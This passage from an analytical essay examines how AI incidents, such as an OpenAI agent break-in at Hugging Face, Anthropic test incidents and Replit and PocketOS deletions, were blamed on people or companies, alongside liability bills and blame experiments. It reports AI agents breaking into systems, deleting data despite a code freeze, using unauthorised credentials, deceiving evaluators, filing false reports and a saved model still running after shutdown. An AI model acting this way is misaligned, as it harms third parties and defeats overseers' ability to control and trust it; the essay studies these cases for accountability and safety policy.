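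The day after OpenAI admitted its involvement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu attributed the danger to the systems themselves, saying "Powerful AI systems can go rogue." According to Klonick, the bill would apply to companies with $500 million in AI revenue and to models trained with at least $100 million worth of computing. The companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

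Klonick thinks a kill switch is the wrong remedy and prefers independent audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to third parties. The Hugging Face case mostly supports her. OpenAI could already shut its agents down, but for days it did not know it needed to. The bill's reporting duty would be more useful than a kill switch, particularly if it covered incidents that injured nobody. Klonick agrees with the bill's sponsors that incident reporting should be mandatory.

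### Liability for what a model does on its own

The SAFE AI Act combines the two approaches. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. As of 4 December 2026, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

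A rule of this kind would fit the break-ins at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests, where the victims had no contract with the developer. If the developer owes damages for any unintended action, it gains little by showing that the model was confused rather than misaligned, and the victim's lawyers have little need to investigate why the model acted as it did. They would have to show that the model caused the damage and that the developer had not intended it. Similarly, a family suing over a death linked to a chatbot can prove a design defect without explaining the chatbot's replies.

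Liability might still indirectly lead to better explanations, because a developer that pays for every break-in has a strong financial reason to learn how to prevent the next one. But the developer would not be obliged to publish what it learned, and it might prefer not to if plaintiffs in other lawsuits had to prove negligence.

### Who has to find out why

None of these American measures clearly requires anyone to explain a model's behaviour. An entry in the AI Incident Database is complete once the editors name a developer, a deployer and a victim. A consumer protection case can end when the FTC shows that a company misled its customers, and a claim under the SAFE AI Act could end when the developer pays. The Kill Switch Act, as Klonick describes it, would require a report and a means of stopping the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to judge a model's aims only when it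 has to decide whether deception was serious enough to report.

The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for developers to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and conduct a "root cause analysis". But Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not said how to do this analysis or what information to use. A developer could therefore trace an incident to an open network connection and stop there, as Anthropic nearly did in July. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs and share them with investigators, which would at least let others check the developer's conclusion.

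It may also be unwise to expect a liability system to produce that answer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems rarely combine learning from incidents with holding companies accountable, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report. American aviation separates the two. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary reporting system that can guarantee anonymity, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. Government evaluators inside AI companies could do similar work if Congress gave them access to the models and transcripts after an incident and made it their job to find out why the model acted.

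## Whether blame on people and companies hid alignment failures

Because databases and laws rarely require anyone to explain a model's behaviour, the first public account of an incident often becomes the lasting one. Those accounts mostly blamed people, settings and companies, and many of them were at least partly right. Blame of this kind hid an alignment failure in a given incident only if three things are true:

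- The incident involved an alignment failure, at least in the looser sense.
- The account that blamed people or companies prevailed with its audience.
- The same audience would have read the incident differently after hearing a different account.

If any of these is false, blaming a person or company did not hide an alignment failure in that incident. The table compares the first public attribution in each case with the evidence available at the time.

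| Case | First attribution, and who made it | What that party stood to gain | Public evidence of misalignment then | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer's death | The companies' design choices, by his mother | Damages | None about why the chatbot answered as it did | None; the parties settled |
| Adam Raine's death | OpenAI's design choices, by his parents | Damages, including punitive damages | The model broke OpenAI's self-harm rule more often in long conversations | OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse |
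| Claude espionage campaign | A Chinese state group, by Anthropic | Less attention to Claude's failed safety training; support for chip controls | Claude's compliance and false reports, but none of its reasoning | None |
| Kiro outage | An engineer's access settings, by Amazon | Sales of Kiro | Employees' account that Kiro chose deletion | None |
| Replit deletion | The agent, by its user | Redress from Replit | The agent broke a stated code freeze | Replit's chief executive accepted responsibility |
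| DataTalks.Club deletion | The owner, by himself | Nothing obvious | Little; a careless mistake is likelier | None |
| PocketOS deletion | The agent and the cloud provider, by the founder | Less blame for PocketOS's own set-up | The agent used a token nobody had given it for the task | None |
| Grok, May 2025 | An employee, by xAI | Less blame for managers | None | None |
| Grok, July 2025 | Partly users, by Musk | A better image for a model about to launch | Grok praised Hitler, which no known instruction asked for | xAI blamed old instructions three days later |
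| Grok images, 2026 | Users, by X | Less legal liability | Grok granted plain requests | None by X; a Dutch judge put the duty to prevent the images on xAI |
| Hugging Face break-in | An unknown attacker using an AI agent, by Hugging Face | Nothing obvious | None that Hugging Face could see | OpenAI blamed its models, then named misalignment |
| Anthropic's test incidents | A misconfigured test, by Anthropic | Customers' confidence; a contrast with OpenAI | One model knew that its target was real | Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness |
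| UK AISI's test | Partly its own test design, by the institute | Nothing; blaming the model would have suited it better | Repeated deception by Mythos 5 | The institute added alignment failures |
| Meta's test incident | An outside tester, by Meta | Distance from the error | None published | None |
| Google's break-ins | Google's model, by news outlets | Readers | None published | None |

In seven of these cases, a company behind the model gave the first explanation, and each time it blamed someone or something other than the model. Only Anthropic later named the model's own behaviour as a cause, for its test incidents. This is a good reason to check companies' first explanations, but it doesn't show that the other six are false, and Amazon's access settings were in fact wrong.

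### Applying the conditions

Two cases probably involved no alignment failure to hide. The DataTalks.Club deletion looks like a careless mistake. The Grok episode of May 2025 looks like bad management, though the text of the altered prompt is missing and could change that judgment.

Outsiders don't have enough evidence to say whether there was an alignment failure in Sewell Setzer's death, the Kiro outage or the incidents at Meta and Google, so the claim that blame on people and companies hid one is untested in these cases. The claim looks weakest for Google, because the first headlines named the model.

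Blame on people did not always prevail. The users at Replit and PocketOS accused the agent from the start, and so did much of the coverage. The UK institute described Mythos 5's deceptions in the same report in which it admitted the faults in its test. X's attempt to blame users for the Grok images persuaded few regulators or plaintiffs. They mostly blamed the company, and they were right to if xAI knowingly released the feature with weak safeguards.

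Four cases remain in which blame on people or companies might have hidden something, apart from the Hugging Face break-in.

Adam Raine's death is a plausible case of blame on a company hiding an alignment failure. The public evidence fits an alignment failure in the looser sense, and the parents' design-defect account prevailed in the courts. Nate Soares explained the death as an alignment failure in a national newspaper within weeks of the lawsuit, but later suits still repeated the parents' account. Lawyers had legal reasons to repeat that account whatever they thought of Soares's argument, so the later suits are weak evidence of how ordinary readers would have reacted.

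Almost everyone treated the espionage campaign as misuse. Even *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a forum post by people who want to halt the development of more general AI, uses it as an example of cyber misuse. It is unclear whether Claude's compliance was an alignment failure, since the attackers may simply have fooled it. Treating the campaign as misuse drew attention away from this question, and perhaps from Claude's false reports to its operators, but nobody has shown that it hid an alignment failure.

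Grok's praise of Hitler was an alignment failure in the looser sense, but most of the blame went to Musk and to xAI's instructions. *Will there be warning shots?*, written weeks later, in August 2025, for the website of a book that Soares co-wrote, lists AIs that call themselves MechaHitler among the warning signs and describes humanity's response to those signs as "a collective shrug". People who already worried about alignment could recognize the incident as an alignment failure without help from xAI, but nobody knows how many others would have.

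Anthropic's test incidents best fit the claim that blame hid alignment failures. The models' behaviour was an alignment failure, but for six weeks Anthropic officially attributed it mostly to the set-up. When the company changed its mind, it also changed its requirements for training and pre-release tests. All three conditions therefore probably held for a while among Anthropic's own staff. The evidence about the public is weaker, because many readers probably never heard the revised account.

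### When the developer blamed its models

If blaming people hides alignment failures, blaming the model should reveal them, and OpenAI's July announcement about Hugging Face is the closest thing to a test of this. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, called the disclosure a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned about existential risk. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers considered the incident the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared.

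Coverage of the espionage campaign eight months earlier had contained very little about loss of control, which gives some support to the idea that framing matters. But the espionage case also had a human attacker to blame, unlike the Hugging Face incident. Reporters might have written about loss of control at Hugging Face however OpenAI described the incident.

Critics' responses do not fit the hypothesis well. Klonick and Khlaaf argued that blaming the models served OpenAI, and many others took a similar view. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told SAN that the real story was OpenAI being "completely reckless" with its models. Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer at Box, found the public relations "a little too clean" because it made both companies look good.

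After OpenAI and METR published their evidence about the models in August, many commentators became more certain that the company was at fault. Bolt (2026) titled an article for the conservative site Townhall *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure*. Eleven days later the *New York Times* reported that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that nobody was monitoring the models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly to meet release dates. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, called for new management and referred to "so-called rogue agents" that do what people program them to do.

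Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They object to "misaligned" as well as "rogue". In their view, a model's outputs result from human decisions, and an investigation that starts from the model's behaviour risks helping the company defend itself. They would treat the incident as a set of ordinary safeguard failures for which OpenAI can be held accountable. Their chronology of events after the break-in is damaging. OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July but did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and on 29 July it found a saved version still running.

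This is a strong case for holding OpenAI responsible, but it gives less reason to ignore why the models acted as they did, because some of the most important human decisions were about training. OpenAI worked backwards from the agents' behaviour to discover that it had been rewarding cheating. A prosecutor who looked only at alerts, credentials and shutdown times could prove negligence without finding this training problem.

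The fear that blaming the models would protect OpenAI has not come true so far. Nguyen and colleagues themselves list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. They complain that officials often talk about rogue agents, but those officials are still investigating the company. A lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* said excuses like "AI did it" do not currently exist in law, and that the company operating a model would be fully liable.

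Ordinary people may also see no conflict between calling an AI rogue and holding the company responsible. In a British YouGov poll about rogue AI, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, and 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing. Only 24% favoured self-regulation and voluntary codes.

### Experiments on dividing blame

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five controlled studies of how people divide blame when a car kills a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car, with one driving and the other ready to intervene. Participants rated each one's blame and causal responsibility on scales up to 100.

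When only one of the two drivers made an error, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, the human's blame score was about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first study, which had 786 participants. The machine also got less blame for the same behaviour if its partner was human. As the main driver, it scored 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when the backup was a person. These results are close to what Elish's moral crumple zone would predict.

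The effect was much smaller in the study that best represents the public. Awad and Levine gave 375 people a realistic newspaper article about such a crash, and the gap between human and machine was about 11 points. The gap fell to 2.6 points when they repeated the study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The direction was the same in 33 of 40 demographic groups, so the tendency is probably real, but a gap this small would rarely determine how somebody reads a news story.

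Participants also rated either the car or the company that made it, and the main analysis combined the two sets of ratings. The studies are therefore evidence that blame can shift from a machine and its maker towards a user, as it might have after Amazon cited "user error". They can't show whether blame shifts from the maker to the machine, as OpenAI's critics feared.

In the first of three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people read scenarios based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned about 8% to the AI and 35% to the company. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one, but this was only a correlation.

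In the third study, Joo tried to change how much of a mind people saw in an AI. The 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. For some of them, Joo named the AI Tony, described it as able to make intentional decisions, and said that it liked playing the guitar. Tony received 10.2% of the blame, compared with 5.8% for the unnamed AI, while the company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Both differences only just reached statistical significance on one-tailed tests, which are more lenient than two-tailed tests.

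The second study, with 163 people, used similar descriptions but let participants rate each party separately, with no fixed total. The AI's blame rose from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. The company's blame also rose slightly, from 5.6 to 6.0, though that change could easily be due to chance. So the company lost blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total. Newspaper readers don't have to do that, and can decide both that OpenAI was negligent and that its models were misaligned.

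Both sets of experiments used short invented scenarios, and Awad and Levine point out that opinion pieces and community leaders also shape how people react to real crashes. More importantly, the experiments measured blame, and a person can blame a company entirely while believing that its model has a dangerous tendency. A direct test would give two groups the same facts about one real incident, tell one group that a misconfiguration caused it and the other that misalignment did, and ask both what they expect more capable models to do. Neither set of experiments included such a test, so it is still mostly a guess whether a different explanation would have changed the public's interpretation.

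### Other reasons for a muted reading

One simpler reason people might not have seen an incident as an alignment failure is that the harm was small. This fits the Kiro outage but explains other cases poorly. The break-in at Hugging Face produced far more discussion of alignment than the deaths of two teenagers, even though it did limited damage. The Next Web reports that every destructive cloud command the agents issued there was in a "dry run" mode, which only tests what a command would do.

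In other cases the misuse was real. Spies directed the 2025 campaign and users asked for the Grok images, so blaming them was accurate. Many people also already worry more about other people than about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about AI potentially threatening human survival, but a Quinnipiac computer scientist said they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. People with those priorities would probably have focused on the Chinese hackers however Anthropic had written its report.

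Missing evidence is probably the main reason for the muted readings of these incidents. Nobody outside Amazon, Meta or Google could responsibly announce that those companies' models were misaligned. If so, opinions should change when evidence appears, and among investigators they did. Anthropic and the UK institute both reached firmer conclusions about the models after running experiments. But this explanation is hard to separate from framing, because the company that writes the first account usually holds the evidence too. Amazon could blame an engineer's settings with little risk of contradiction while its postmortem stayed private.

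Finally, earlier exaggeration had made people sceptical of claims about AI behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a pattern of sensational claims makes true ones less credible. SAN gives an example from a month before the Hugging Face incident, when the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. One analyst made a joke implying that the model could only have reached those systems by going in person to Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency is based.

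Who delivers a warning also matters. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested arguments for taking catastrophic risk seriously that relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found these arguments fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. People supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so changing how they interpret an incident might not change what they want done.

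Scepticism explains why people resisted an alignment reading even when the developer itself offered one, which the framing hypothesis can't explain. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) blames the July panic on people who accepted an industry story about powerful agents. That is a fair criticism of some early coverage. But Higgins also writes that the agents turned out to be badly restricted rather than "hacking", and METR's evidence shows that they were both. Distrust of OpenAI's account seems to have led Higgins to dismiss the part that independent researchers had confirmed.

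### Predictions that people would explain warning shots away

Alignment writers had expected something like the Hugging Face incident for years. But according to *Preparing for a warning shot*, early arguments about AI safety often assumed that the world would go quickly from "seems fine" to catastrophe, with no public display of misalignment in between. The incident has refuted that assumption, at least if a non-catastrophic display is enough to refute it.

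In his 2024 essay *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He had in mind Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that had threatened users the year before. In his view, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, by definition, so a sceptic can always describe it as an easily patched bug and accuse everyone else of treating software as human. Gwern predicted that companies would patch the bug, people would get used to such incidents, and the underlying problem would remain.

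Several incidents followed that course closely. xAI deleted its old instructions, Amazon added peer review and Replit separated its databases. Gwern also anticipated the complaint about treating software as human, which critics of OpenAI made repeatedly. He did not anticipate that those critics would consider the incident extremely serious. They rejected the language of rogue AI because they thought it excused a reckless company.

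*Will there be warning shots?* predicted that if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say that "the real risk was AI being wielded by the wrong hands all along" and ask to build better AI for defence. Three months later, Anthropic responded to the espionage campaign in much the same way, arguing that the abilities the attackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for cyber defence. This was a good forecast of what a company would say, although the harm was far smaller than in the invented example and Anthropic's argument may be correct.

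The page did worse on other points. It predicted that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news", yet the Hugging Face break-in was on front pages for weeks. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to help slow automated AI development if it outran human control, and over 125 British lawmakers backed a campaign to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, according to The Next Web. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) put the share at 64%. "A collective shrug" no longer describes the public mood, though one poll can't show how much the incident contributed.

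The page also said that nobody could analyse in detail what goes wrong inside an AI, whereas engineers had traced the Apollo 1 fire to its probable origin in a few feet of wire. OpenAI and Anthropic have since traced bad behaviour to particular training tasks and decisions. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and these explanations are still much less precise than the one for Apollo 1.

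Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, predicted in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that such an event would by default lead to "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy". She imagined an AI that kills intensive-care patients in several hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a firmware update, and by the time investigators find the true cause, most people have stopped following the story. Much less was at stake in Anthropic's reversal, but many reporters had similarly moved on to a fourth break-in by the time the better explanation appeared.

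Her prediction fits the Hugging Face incident less well, since the misattribution to an unknown attacker lasted only five days. "Confusion" is also such a broad term that almost any argument about an incident would confirm her prediction. Elmore was more specific about what makes a warning shot work. People must already know what the event would mean, they must recognise it quickly, and it must point them to a next step. Safety researchers met the first two conditions in July, but the next step was less obvious. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* helps explain why, because it argues that people can attribute an event to AI without becoming hostile to further AI development. If a foreign rival uses AI to attack, for instance, the paper predicts that people will mostly be angry at the rival.

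After the Hugging Face incident, people directed much of their anger at OpenAI. Soares told the Associated Press that the world should take it as a warning not to make AI models smarter. Marcus wanted new management at one company. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, concluded that Europe had to move faster to build its own AI.
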